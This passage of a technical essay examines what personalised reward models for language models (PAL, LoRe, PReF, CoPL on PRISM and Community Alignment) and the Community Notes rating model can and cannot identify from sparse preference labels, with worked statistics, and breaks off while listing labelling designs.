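Modern embeddings are large. The language model Llama 3 8B represents each piece of text internally with 4,096 numbers, so $M$ would have about 8.4 million unknown entries. With free ideal points and responses in general position, an annotator's labels would reveal nothing about $M$ until the 4,097th. At one label a minute, reaching that label would take each person about 68 hours. Random assignment and an assumed population remove this threshold, but the analyst still needs many millions of labels to estimate $M$.

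Compressing the embeddings to ten dimensions would reduce $M$ to 55 entries and the threshold to 11 labels. But people's preferences may depend on something the compression removed, such as tone if the ten dimensions mostly describe topic. Personalisation needs few dimensions anyway. Massimino and Davenport find that, even with a known distance and no noise, the number of random comparisons needed to locate a person grows almost in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the permitted error.

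Wang and colleagues see this as a reason to train foundation models towards representations with low-rank structure, which could later be aligned to human preferences with fewer resources. They leave open whether an analyst can find suitable subspaces in existing embeddings.

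## PRISM and Community Alignment: personalised reward models with little overlap

PRISM and Community Alignment are public datasets that record which person gave each preference label, so an analyst can try to fit an ideal point for each person. In PRISM, no two people judged the same responses. Community Alignment has some overlap, but most of its labels are on responses that only one person saw. Personalised reward models represent responses by features of their text, so people who never judged the same responses can still be compared.

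### PRISM: a separate star for each participant

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people to hold six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four models answered the first message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two responses per turn. The resulting dataset contains 8,011 conversations, 27,172 sets of responses and 68,371 scores.

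Each set of responses is an item with exactly one annotator. The annotator-item graph therefore consists of 1,500 disconnected stars, so without further assumptions the labels can't show how any two participants differ. The later turns are also less informative about each person, because two responses from one model tend to be alike and get similar scores.

### Community Alignment: overlap on first turns

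In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected more labels per person and planned some overlap. Annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four responses on each turn of a conversation. The first prompt came from a prepared list or from the annotator, and the annotator wrote all later prompts.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
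|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts with at least 10 annotators | none | 2,582 |

If each conversation supplied one independent label, the reliability of an ideal point could reach at most 0.60 in PRISM and 0.87 in Community Alignment, and only if the item parameters were known.

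A shared prompt is a shared item only if people also saw the same responses. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2,582 cases as prompts in one place and as "prompt-response sets" in another. The second description implies identical responses, which an analyst can check by comparing the texts. The overlap covers only first turns. A typical annotator made 67 comparisons in 26 conversations, so roughly 60% of their labels are on later turns.

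At ten labels each, the 2,582 items account for at least 25,820 labels, which is 11% of the dataset, or about seven labels per annotator if they are evenly spread. A one-dimensional ideal-point model of these items would have 8,765 unknowns, even with free discriminations and thresholds, so the shared labels are enough by count alone. The estimates would be rough, because a threshold estimated from ten labels has a standard error of at least 0.63. The annotator-item graph may also split into disconnected parts by language, because 66% of comparisons are not in English. Unless some annotators worked in two languages, Italian and Brazilian annotators would have no items in common.

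Community Alignment is at most the first preference dataset for general chatbot conversations in which different annotators labelled the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues claim more broadly that it is the first preference dataset with such overlap apart from DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, but TL;DR and Pick-a-Pic also have overlap. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses TL;DR, a 2020 dataset in which several annotators labelled the same pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Chen and colleagues count 12,487 image pairs in Pick-a-Pic that different users labelled.

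Zhang and colleagues also ran a survey with far more overlap. They showed each of 15,000 people a random 20 of 60 prompts, with the same four responses to each prompt, translated where necessary. Each prompt therefore had about 5,000 answers, and two participants shared about seven prompts on average. For each prompt, three of the responses were chosen to differ along a known dimension, such as traditional against secular values. People's average choices varied widely in all five countries, but some of that variation is noise. Each person saw about seven prompts on each of the two main dimensions, if the prompts were evenly split. If people picked at random among responses scored 0, 0.5 and 1, their averages over seven prompts would have a standard deviation of 0.15.

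The survey also shows why the choice of responses matters. If all four responses express secular values, their discriminations on that dimension are close to zero, and no number of labels can locate an annotator on it. When 21 models generated four responses independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained one with traditional values. The share rose to 60% when a model wrote all four together with an instruction to represent diverse values. Zhang and colleagues used this method for three of the four first-turn responses in Community Alignment.

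### Features instead of shared items

Write $a_j$ and $b_j$ for the embeddings of item $j$'s two responses, each taken together with its prompt. PAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, builds every ideal point from the same $K$ prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_K$. With a logistic curve, its basic version is

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=\|f(b_j)-f(u_i)\|^2-\|f(a_j)-f(u_i)\|^2,\qquad u_i=\sum_{k=1}^K w_{ik}\,p_k.$$

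Each annotator's weights $w_{ik}$ are nonnegative and sum to one. All annotators share the prototypes and the function $f$, a small neural network that maps embeddings into a space where distance should match preference. Each annotator therefore has only $K-1$ free parameters, rather than one for each of the thousands of embedding dimensions. In a second version, the prototypes depend on the prompt, so the model can represent someone who wants a terse answer about code and a warm one about grief.

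LoRe, by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, drops the distances and gives each response $K$ basic rewards, which each user weights differently. In its simplest form, the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r_i(x,y)=w_i^\top A\,e(x,y),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=w_i^\top A(a_j-b_j).$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the embedding and $A$ is a shared matrix with $K$ rows. LoRe's weights are also non-negative and sum to one.

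If $f$ is linear, PAL's log-odds are the weighted average of the log-odds that the $K$ prototypes would have, so PAL is a version of LoRe in which each basic reward is minus the squared distance to one prototype.

In both models, an item's discrimination and threshold are functions of its text, so labels on different responses can inform the same parameters. Suppose Ada prefers a terse answer about loans and Dan prefers a thorough answer about gardening. The model can estimate a difference between their preferences if terseness corresponds to the same direction in both embeddings and matters equally in both topics.

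### Two methods that still use overlap

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF, which has the same form as LoRe but allows negative weights. PReF starts from a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. A singular value decomposition, which approximates the matrix by a few patterns, supplies starting values for the users' weights and the items' basic rewards. A neural network then learns to predict those rewards from text.

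PRISM's matrix has only one label per column, so Shenfeld and colleagues added synthetic labels until every prompt had 50. They call learning from most existing datasets "ill-posed" because several users rarely label the same pair. This is correct when each item has its own free parameters, but if rewards depend on text, the problem can be well-posed without overlap, though only if the features are adequate and each person gives enough labels.

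*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) depends on overlap even more directly. It builds a graph of users and responses, with a positive edge when a user preferred a response and a negative edge when they rejected it. A neural network repeatedly updates each user's vector from the responses they judged, and each response's vector from the users who judged it. Information about one user can therefore reach another through a response they both judged. In a second stage, a reward model takes new text as input and uses the user's vector to select one of several sets of adjustments to its parameters.

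For a new user, CoPL averages the vectors of existing users who preferred a response that the new user also preferred, giving more weight to those who fit the new user's other labels. PRISM's graph consists of disconnected stars, so information would never pass from one participant to another, and a new user would have no neighbours to average.

### What the fitted weights leave undetermined

Another method makes it easier to see what such models identify. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares, $\bar w$, and a personal deviation $\delta_i$. Let $V$ be the matrix whose $K$ columns are the basic reward directions (LoRe's $A^\top$). The log-odds are then

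$$(a_j-b_j)^\top V\bar w+(a_j-b_j)^\top V\delta_i.$$

This is the ideal-point equation, with $\delta_i$ as the ideal point, $V^\top(a_j-b_j)$ as the discrimination and the first term as minus the threshold. It has the same ambiguities. The analyst can multiply $V$ on the right by any invertible matrix and adjust the weights to match, or subtract a vector from $\bar w$ and add it to every $\delta_i$, without changing any prediction.

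An individual column of $V$ therefore cannot be interpreted on its own. A column that looks like "formality" in one fit could be a mixture of formality and length in another fit with identical predictions. Given enough varied labels, the data identify person $i$'s reward function, $V(\bar w+\delta_i)$, and the space that the columns span.

Requiring weights to be non-negative and sum to one removes only some of this freedom. Suppose everyone's ideal point lies between 0.3 and 0.7 on a line. Prototypes at 0 and 1 can produce all of these points, and so can prototypes at 0.3 and 0.7. A person at 0.3 is a mixture in the first case and a pure type in the second. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so a prototype need not correspond to any actual group of people.

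The condition of "enough varied labels" is also hard to meet. PRISM's 68,371 scores in 27,172 sets provide at most 41,199 independent reward differences. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, 1,500 people and eight basic rewards, the combined directions have $8\times(4{,}096+1{,}500-8)=44{,}704$ unknowns. Even if every reward difference were known exactly, a penalty or another assumption would have to determine the remaining unknowns. If the model fits $K$ unrestricted weights for each person and each person gives at most $K$ labels, almost any basis fits the labels, for the same reason that every distance fitted in the impossibility theorem for learned distances.

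The model's estimates for new users are limited further. The usual procedure freezes the basis and estimates only the new weights, so it can capture only preferences along directions already learned. If the basis covers length and formality, a new user who cares only about humour will appear to have no strong preference, or to care about whichever of the two happened to accompany the humour. LoRe also can't represent a new user as more extreme than the most extreme basic reward, or as disliking something that all the basic rewards favour.

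### Held-out accuracy

Most of these studies measure held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response a higher reward. A personalised model should beat one that treats everyone alike:

| Test | People | Labels per person | One model for all | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, TL;DR | real | 100 | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| Bose and colleagues, TL;DR | real | 150 | 63.2% | 66.2% |
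| Bose and colleagues, PersonalLLM | simulated | 45 | 86.3% | 94.3% |
| Bose and colleagues, PersonalLLM | simulated, new | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Choi and colleagues, two groups | simulated | 8 | 61.8% | 63.8% |
| Choi and colleagues, four groups | simulated | 16 | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | real, new | 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | real, new | 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
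| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | real, new | 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | real, new | 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

With simulated users, a few labels can be enough when the assumed structure is right. In PersonalLLM, each user's preferences are a weighted combination of ten reward models, which is exactly what LoRe assumes. The results for real people are much weaker. On TL;DR, Chen and colleagues found that PAL predicted 59.3% of choices with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. They attribute this to the labelling instructions, since the TL;DR project kept only annotators who agreed often enough with its researchers' judgements.

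Bose and colleagues had reported a much larger gain on PRISM. With about four labels per person, LoRe reached 71% for existing and new users alike, while a single reward model reached 64% and 61%. But Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the released code, which formatted preferred responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the winner from the punctuation. In their rerun, correcting the error lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. Correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the error had affected the published results. It may also have affected PAL's 70.8% for existing users in the same comparison.

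CoPL's sparse tests have more overlap between users than their low coverage implies. Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 users who each labelled 8 or 16 of 25,993 pairs. With eight labels per user, each user covers only 0.03% of the pairs, but each pair has about three labels, so each user shares a pair with roughly 25 others.

Most of the information about individual preferences appears to come from those shared items. When Choi and colleagues replaced the graph-based user vectors with freely fitted ones in the test with four groups, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 56.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model without personalisation. The first stage alone, which needs no text, predicted 90% of held-out labels on responses already in the graph. The final reward model has to score new responses from their text, and even a model given everyone's group reached only 61.5% on that task. For new responses,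 the main limit was therefore how well a small language model could detect the relevant qualities in the text.

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, not including PAL, LoRe, PReF or CoPL, on three datasets with at most eight annotators and thousands of labels per annotator. Personalisation helped most where people disagreed most, and methods differed by up to 36% on such data. On TL;DR, where at least one of five annotators dissented on 49% of pairs, nearly all methods performed alike. One simulated user agreed with the majority only a third of the time. A model trained only on that user's labels captured their preferences, but a model that pooled information across users captured them only partly, just as shrinkage pulls estimates for people with unusual views toward the average. For new users, the best method needed between 30 and 300 labels to approach the accuracy of a model trained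 on a user's full data.

### Does the personal part predict anything?

A personalised model can beat the pretrained reward model just by learning what most people in the dataset like, so the improvement alone isn't evidence of personalisation. To check for this, Eldagla and colleagues set all the personal deviations $\delta_i$ to zero after training. They used 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each (a choice among four responses yields three pairs). The full model beat the pretrained one by 3 percentage points, and removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Weakening or removing the penalty on the deviations made no difference, and neither did restricting the test to people with at least 250 pairs.

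On both Community Alignment and PRISM, the direction fitted to a person predicted their held-out choices no better than the direction fitted to a random other person.

A null result like this could mean that the method can't find individual differences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data with known differences. They first simulated 60 people who all judged the same pool of responses and often wanted opposite things. A person's own direction outperformed a stranger's by 40 points. They then altered PRISM's real embeddings so that two groups had opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. A lack of labels therefore can't explain why the method found no differences as large and simple as these in PRISM.

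Real differences may be weaker, or spread over many directions. The embeddings came from a reward model trained to predict a common preference, so they may poorly represent the qualities people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests that people do differ when responses clearly differ in values. I would conclude from the null result only that this method can't recover annotators' differences from these labels and features, not that annotators share one set of tastes.

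Shenfeld and colleagues report a more encouraging result from 28 volunteers. They used 15 answers from each volunteer to personalise GPT-4o's responses, and the volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time. However, the comparison was with GPT-4o's default response, so the changes may have improved the responses for everyone. Showing each volunteer a response personalised for somebody else would have tested this.

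### Accurate prediction without the right direction

The shared direction predicted 66.6% of choices by people outside the training data, compared with 63.8% for the pretrained model. This is evidence that the features carry information across people, but it doesn't show that the fitted direction is the true one.

Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment annotators in half and fitted a shared direction to each half. The two directions ranked responses almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92 between their scores, but the vectors themselves were quite different, with a cosine of 0.37 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

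Both numbers can be true because prediction tests a direction only on the responses that occur. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embedding differences, the correlation between the scores from directions $v$ and $v'$ is

$$\frac{v^\top\Sigma v'}{\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}\,\sqrt{v'^\top\Sigma v'}}.$$

Features that hardly vary between responses barely affect the correlation between two reward models' scores. Take two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.3, and let $v=(1,0.68)$ and $v'=(1,-0.68)$. The scores have a correlation of 0.92 and the vectors a cosine of 0.37, as in the experiment. Yet increasing the second feature raises the score under $v$ and lowers it under $v'$. If a developer trained a language model against each, the two models could behave very differently, because training can produce responses in which the second feature varies much more.

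Positions can be wrong in the same way. Even in the simulated population, where people's own directions predicted well, the method matched only about half of the people to their own true direction rather than someone else's. In the altered PRISM data, strengthening the planted signal eightfold left accuracy at 83%, but alignment between the fitted basis and the planted direction fell from 0.67 to 0.10.

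### A test of the fitted positions

To find out whether fitted positions describe people, an analyst needs a second measurement of the same people that doesn't rely on the same features. The overlap in Community Alignment makes one possible:

1. Fit the text-based model to the labels on each annotator's own prompts, and record everyone's weights.
2. Fit an ideal-point model to the shared items alone, with free discriminations and thresholds and no text features.
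3. Using half of the annotators, find the one shift and linear map that best converts the first set of positions into the second. Then measure the correlation for the other half.
4. Repeat the procedure with simulated annotators whose positions are known, on the same items, to learn how high the correlation could be.

The last step matters because noise limits the correlation even if the text-based model is right. With seven shared labels and 60 others per person, a single dimension and discriminations of 1, the best-case reliabilities are 0.64 and 0.94. Even if the positions are real, the two sets of estimates could then correlate at no more than $\sqrt{0.64\times0.94}$, or about 0.77. A correlation near that limit would be good evidence that the positions are real. If the correlation were near zero while predictions remained accurate, the accuracy would have to come from what people have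 in common.

Agreement between the two measurements would not show what the positions mean, because a habit of choosing the longest response would appear in both. Testing the meaning of a dimension requires new items that differ in only one quality, such as the same answer in formal and informal wording. Two directions can give the same predictions for ordinary responses but opposite predictions for such pairs, and people's choices would then show which direction is wrong.

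## Community Notes: a rating matrix completed by regularisation

Community Notes is a fact-checking programme on the social network X. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Researchers call this bridging, which here means ranking notes by agreement across viewpoints, not linking two scales through shared items.

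The programme began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published its model, which predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_uf_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is a global mean, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. The product of the rater's factor $f_u$ and the note's factor $f_n$ is the part of the rating that comes from viewpoint. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0.

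The Community Notes model is nearly the one-dimensional ideal-point model. The rater's factor is an ideal point, the note's factor is a discrimination, and the note's intercept is minus a threshold. However, the model also includes a leniency term for each rater, and its prediction is linear instead of logistic. In the 2022 version, a note qualified for display if its intercept was at least 0.40. The system therefore outputs an item parameter and needs the raters' positions only to estimate it.

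In the first 45 weeks, 7,544 raters submitted 160,677 ratings, with 15,368 notes available to rate. The median note had 4 ratings, and the median rater had given 8. Wojcik and colleagues called estimation from these data "noisy and under-determined". The ratings outnumber the model's unknowns, of which there are about 46,000 (two per rater and two per note), but a single rating can't determine both a note's intercept and its factor, even if the rater's parameters are known.

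Wojcik and colleagues therefore kept only notes with at least 5 ratings and raters with at least 10. This left 124,241 ratings of 7,088 notes by 3,261 raters, and raised the medians to 10 per note and 22 per rater. They then chose the parameters that minimise

$$\sum(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+0.15\Big(\mu^2+\sum_u i_u^2+\sum_n i_n^2\Big)+0.03\Big(\sum_u f_u^2+\sum_n f_n^2\Big).$$

### What the penalties decide

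The penalties steady the estimates, but they also settle questions that would stay open even if everyone rated every note without error. One is where to put the origin, because the predictions survive the usual shift of an ideal-point scale by a constant $c$:

$$f_u\to f_u+c,\qquad i_n\to i_n-c\,f_n.$$

Shifting the origin doesn't matter for comparing raters, but in Community Notes it changes the number that determines whether a note appears. Suppose two camps sit at −1 and +1 and give a note average ratings of 0.9 and 0.3. If the origin is midway between them, the note's support there is 0.6. If the origin is at −0.5, it is 0.75. The penalty on rater factors tends to pull this supposedly neutral point towards the average rater, and so towards a camp that supplies most of the raters.

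The analyst can also move a constant from $\mu$ to all the note intercepts. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X's algorithm estimated $\mu$ at 0.17 on data published in 2025. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) reports 0.585 from a refit of 2024 data with equal penalties on the rater and note parameters and none on $\mu$. The data differ too, but a threshold of 0.40 is hard to interpret without knowing the penalties used in the fit.

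Once the origin is fixed, identifying a note's intercept requires raters at different positions. If the analyst knows the raters' parameters and drops the penalties, fitting a note is an ordinary regression of its ratings (minus $\mu$ and each rater's leniency) on the raters' positions. The note's intercept is the height of the regression line at zero. With $n$ ratings and error variance $\sigma^2$, its variance is

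$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{\bar f^2}{s^2}\right),$$

where $\bar f$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the raters' positions. Goyal and colleagues' standard model had a squared error of about 0.08 on held-out ratings. Taking that as $\sigma^2$, ten ratings from raters centred on zero give a standard error of about 0.09. If the raters average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the analyst has to extrapolate to zero, and the standard error is 0.37.

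If all the raters are at the same position, only the penalties can divide the credit. Suppose ten raters at +1 all find a note helpful, and each rating is 0.5 above what $\mu$ and the rater's leniency predict. The model needs $i_n+f_n$ to be about 0.5. An intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0 fit perfectly, as do an intercept of 0 and a factor of 0.5. For raters at position $f$, the penalised solution satisfies

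$$\frac{i_n}{f f_n}=\frac{\lambda_f}{\lambda_i f^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the penalty on intercepts and $\lambda_f$ the penalty on factors. With $f=1$ and penalties of 0.15 and 0.03, the note gets one sixth of the credit and shared viewpoint gets five sixths. Other penalties give other answers:

| Penalty on intercepts | Penalty on factors | Note intercept, all ten raters at +1 | Note intercept, five at +1 and five at −1 |
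|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The penalties determine whether the note passes 0.40 when all its raters come from one side, but they hardly matter when raters come from both. Another thousand "helpful" ratings from raters at +1 would not change the one-sided column, so the problem is identification rather than precision. We also can't use held-out ratings from the same side to tell which row is right, because all three predict them almost equally well.

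Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on intercepts because they considered displaying a bad note worse than missing a good one. Goyal and colleagues note that such a penalty is mathematically equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. But the five-to-one ratio reflects Wojcik and colleagues' judgement about which error is worse, not an estimate of how much helpfulness and viewpoint vary. Relying on that judgement seems a sensible way to choose an assumption the data can't test.

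### Raters who look neutral

The same penalties shrink the raters' positions. If everything else is known, the penalty multiplies a rater's estimated position by

$$\frac{S_u}{S_u+\lambda_f},\qquad S_u=\sum_{n\text{ rated by }u}f_n^2.$$

Goyal and colleagues point out that, in a bridging system, regularisation leaves a rater with few ratings near zero, so the model treats them as politically neutral. Neutral raters' approval counts most towards a note's helpfulness. Shrinkage towards the mean therefore puts raters whose views are unknown in the group with the most influence, whereas in other applications it is a cautious response to scarce labels.

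The formula also shows that the information about a rater's position depends on the factors of the notes they rate as well as the number of ratings. One rating of a note with a factor of 0.5 is as informative as 25 ratings of notes with a factor of 0.1. Someone who mostly rates notes about obvious scams, which tend to have small factors, can therefore look neutral even after many ratings.

Suppose the ten raters at +1 had each rated ten earlier notes, all with a factor of 0.05. Their estimated positions would be 0.45, and the intercept of the note they all like would be 0.24 instead of 0.08. The raters and the note are unchanged, but the model now attributes agreement that came from a shared viewpoint to the note itself.

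The effect is visible in real data. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and used a standard coefficient that exceeds 0.555 when a distribution has two peaks. The coefficient for the main factor was 0.378 among all 1.07 million raters, but 0.597 among those with at least 50 ratings. Some apparent centrists are therefore probably partisans with few ratings, although very active raters may also be more partisan than others.

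Goyal and colleagues propose a correction that gives each rater a sensitivity to helpfulness, $\rho_u\ge0$:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+\rho_ui_n+f_uf_n.$$

A rater whose ratings follow the notes' estimated helpfulness, after allowing for viewpoint, gets a higher $\rho_u$ and more influence. In a test on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, the corrected model reduced squared error on held-out ratings by 2.6%. At 20 to 160 ratings per note, it matched the standard model's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings.

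The second test measures each model's accuracy by how close its estimate is to its own later one. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a model which settled quickly on a wrong value would also do well, so they ran simulations in which they knew the true helpfulness. The standardised squared error fell from 0.107 to 0.101 when all raters were equally sensitive to helpfulness, and from 0.194 to 0.143 when 30% ignored it.

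These gains are worthwhile, but the correction does little about raters who merely look neutral. Its penalty pulls $\rho_u$ towards 1, so a rater with a short record still has a position near zero and normal influence. Sensitivity is also hard to measure for such raters. When Goyal and colleagues split each person's ratings in half, the two sensitivity estimates correlated at 0.89 for raters with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50.

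The correction also needs new identifying assumptions. With $\rho_u$ free, helpfulness and viewpoint are two factors of the same form, so the analyst could mix them without changing any prediction. Goyal and colleagues keep them separate by requiring $\rho_u$ to be non-negative, shrinking it towards 1, and starting the fit from the standard model's solution.

### What 212.9 million ratings settled

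In 2022, a second viewpoint factor reduced the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073, and Wojcik and colleagues kept one factor to avoid overfitting. Andreou and Sirivianos had far more ratings, 212.9 million, but these filled only 0.009% of the matrix, compared with 0.5% after filtering in 2022. The parameters were still much easier to estimate, because the average rater had given about 200 ratings instead of 38 and the average note had received 91 instead of 18.

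With this much data, a second factor clearly helps, lowering the typical error on held-out ratings from 0.294 to 0.278. X replaced the data before Andreou and Sirivianos could test a third factor, so they repeated the comparison on a newer release with 55.7 million ratings. The error was 0.377 with no factors, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three, so the second factor was again worth having but the third added almost nothing.

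They also showed that a factor can account for a large share of the variance in note factors without being real. In their main fit, the second factor accounts for 43% of that variance. When they shuffled the ratings at random, the two factors still split the variance equally, even though the error on held-out ratings didn't improve at all.

A second factor could still reflect the topics of notes more than the views of raters. To test this, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without notes about COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings on the two topics. Adding the second factor reduced the prediction error from 0.335 to 0.271 for COVID and from 0.352 to 0.282 for Ukraine, so raters differ in a second way that carries over from one topic to another.

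As in any ideal-point model with more than one dimension, the data can't determine the rotation of the axes. With two factors, the penalties can't determine it either, although Goyal and colleagues write that they settle both scale and rotation. Rotating a set of vectors doesn't change their squared lengths, so the penalties settle only the scale. Equal penalties on rater and note factors determine three of the four degrees of freedom in a $2\times2$ matrix $H$, and the angle remains free.

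Andreou and Sirivianos choose the angle by convention, so that the first axis captures as much of the variation in note factors as possible. When they resampled the notes 400 times, this axis moved by only 0.14 degrees. The angle is therefore precise, but it depends on which notes people wrote. With more notes about vaccines and fewer about elections, the axis could rotate even if no rater's views changed.

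They interpret the first axis as left-right politics and the second as trust in institutions, based on where the topics fall. The COVID and Ukraine test doesn't confirm the second label, because its second axis was about equally correlated with both axes of the main fit (0.26 in absolute value).

Comparing the axes with outside data can clarify what they mean. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the system's single factor with independent ideology scales in 13 countries. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, the factor aligned with left-right position and partly with hostility to elites, as one would expect if a single factor has to represent two kinds of disagreement.

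Rotation doesn't affect which notes qualify, because it doesn't change the origin or the intercepts. How to treat disagreement on the second axis is a separate choice. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters on the first axis, X displayed 71.5% of those nearest the centre of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. The furthest notes had low intercepts in the two-factor fit too, so adding a factor wouldn't by itself get them displayed.

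### Raters choose their notes

A larger dataset also can't correct for how contributors come to rate notes. Wojcik and colleagues report that contributors mostly rated notes they came across during normal Twitter use, so people who followed an author were more likely to rate notes on that author's posts. They also cite research finding that contributors tended to rate notes from the opposing political side. Whether a rating is missing therefore depends on the viewpoints the model is supposed to estimate.

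How much this matters depends on why people choose which notes to rate. If the choice depends on the viewpoints of the rater and the note, but not on anything else about how the rater would judge that note, the existing ratings still follow the model. Selection then doesn't bias estimates that treat every parameter as a fixed effect, but it can produce a design that identifies very little.

If raters were assigned at random from two equally large camps, only one in 512 notes with ten ratings would have all its raters from one camp, and further ratings would soon correct the imbalance. When raters choose which notes to rate, a note can collect a thousand ratings from one camp, and the penalties will still determine its intercept. If people rated only their own side's notes, or only the other side's, the rater-note graph would split into two components, and the ratings alone couldn't put both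 sides' notes on one scale.

Selection also undermines the penalties, which, like random effects, assume that people's positions are unrelated to which items they label. If someone rates only three notes, all on one party's posts, that choice is evidence about their position, but the model doesn't use it.

The problem is worse if whether people rate a note depends on the rating they would give. Suppose 100 people from one camp see a note. In the first scenario, 50 find it helpful and 50 don't, but only 10% of the supporters and 40% of the critics rate it, which gives 5 helpful and 20 unhelpful ratings. In the second, only 20 find it helpful, and a quarter of each group rate it, which gives the same counts. If the other camp's average is 0.8, the note's support midway between the camps is 0.65 in the first scenario and 0.5 in the second.

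The ratings aren't enough to tell these scenarios apart, however many people take part. Knowing who saw the note and stayed silent wouldn't help either, since there are 75 silent people in both. Asking a random sample of everyone who saw the note would show which scenario is the real one, provided they answered.

The system also introduces selection by filtering raters after a first fit. The 2022 version removed authors of poorly rated notes and raters for whom fewer than 66% of relevant ratings matched the provisional outcomes. This discarded about half of the raters and ratings. The filter was meant to remove careless raters, but people with unusual views were presumably also more likely to fail it.

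Displaying a note also changes who rates it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. Ratings surged once a note appeared. Raters with views similar to those of the note's author became more supportive, and those with opposing views became more negative.

If the model were correct, a new mix of viewpoints would barely change a note's intercept, because the factors would account for the difference. The losses therefore suggest that opponents with a low opinion of a note became more likely to rate it, or that a single factor describes their reaction badly. Some notes would have lost their status anyway, because a note is more likely to pass the threshold when its estimated intercept is too high.

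I would treat Chuai and colleagues' division of raters into similar and opposed with some caution. They estimated 200 factors for each rater and note without a regularisation penalty, which means about 156 million unknowns for 34.6 million ratings. The estimated similarity between two raters must therefore depend partly on the random starting values and on when training stopped.

Truong and colleagues used simulations to measure how far the algorithm's estimates are from the truth. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed 1.3% of the notes that deserved display. With a realistic pattern of sparse ratings, it missed roughly 40% or more, although all the raters were still honest. Sparsity isn't the only reason, because helpfulness also varied more between notes in the second set.

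Errors increased when raters preferred notes from their own side and decreased when they preferred notes from the other side. This is expected, since approval across sides can't come from a shared viewpoint. The share of missed notes rose above 80% when raters varied greatly in leniency. When notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those displayed shouldn't have been.

These rates overstate how bad the output was in the simplest case, with no polarisation or preference for either side. There, the displayed notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than those that deserved display, so many of the errors must have been close calls. Missed notes are also partly due to the penalties, which pull intercepts towards zero while the threshold stays at 0.40.

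The best evidence that the 2022 system worked despite self-selection comes from a survey of people who didn't choose what to rate. Wojcik and colleagues showed randomly selected notes to Twitter users outside the programme. Notes chosen by the model scored about 3 percentage points higher on helpfulness among Democrats and 10 points higher among Republicans than notes chosen by simpler methods, including a supermajority vote. The comparison covered only 38 notes, but it didn't require estimating anyone's position.

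## One labelling budget under four assignment designs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 annotators who will each give 10 labels, and only has to decide who labels what. This is a constructed example. Its standard errors are best cases, which assume the Rasch model and evenly balanced items unless stated otherwise. The developer assigns annotators at random under one of four designs:

- Design A puts every label on a new item.
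- Design B gives everyone the same 10 items.
- Design C gives everyone 4 anchor items and spreads the other 6,000 labels over 1,200 items, with five annotators each.
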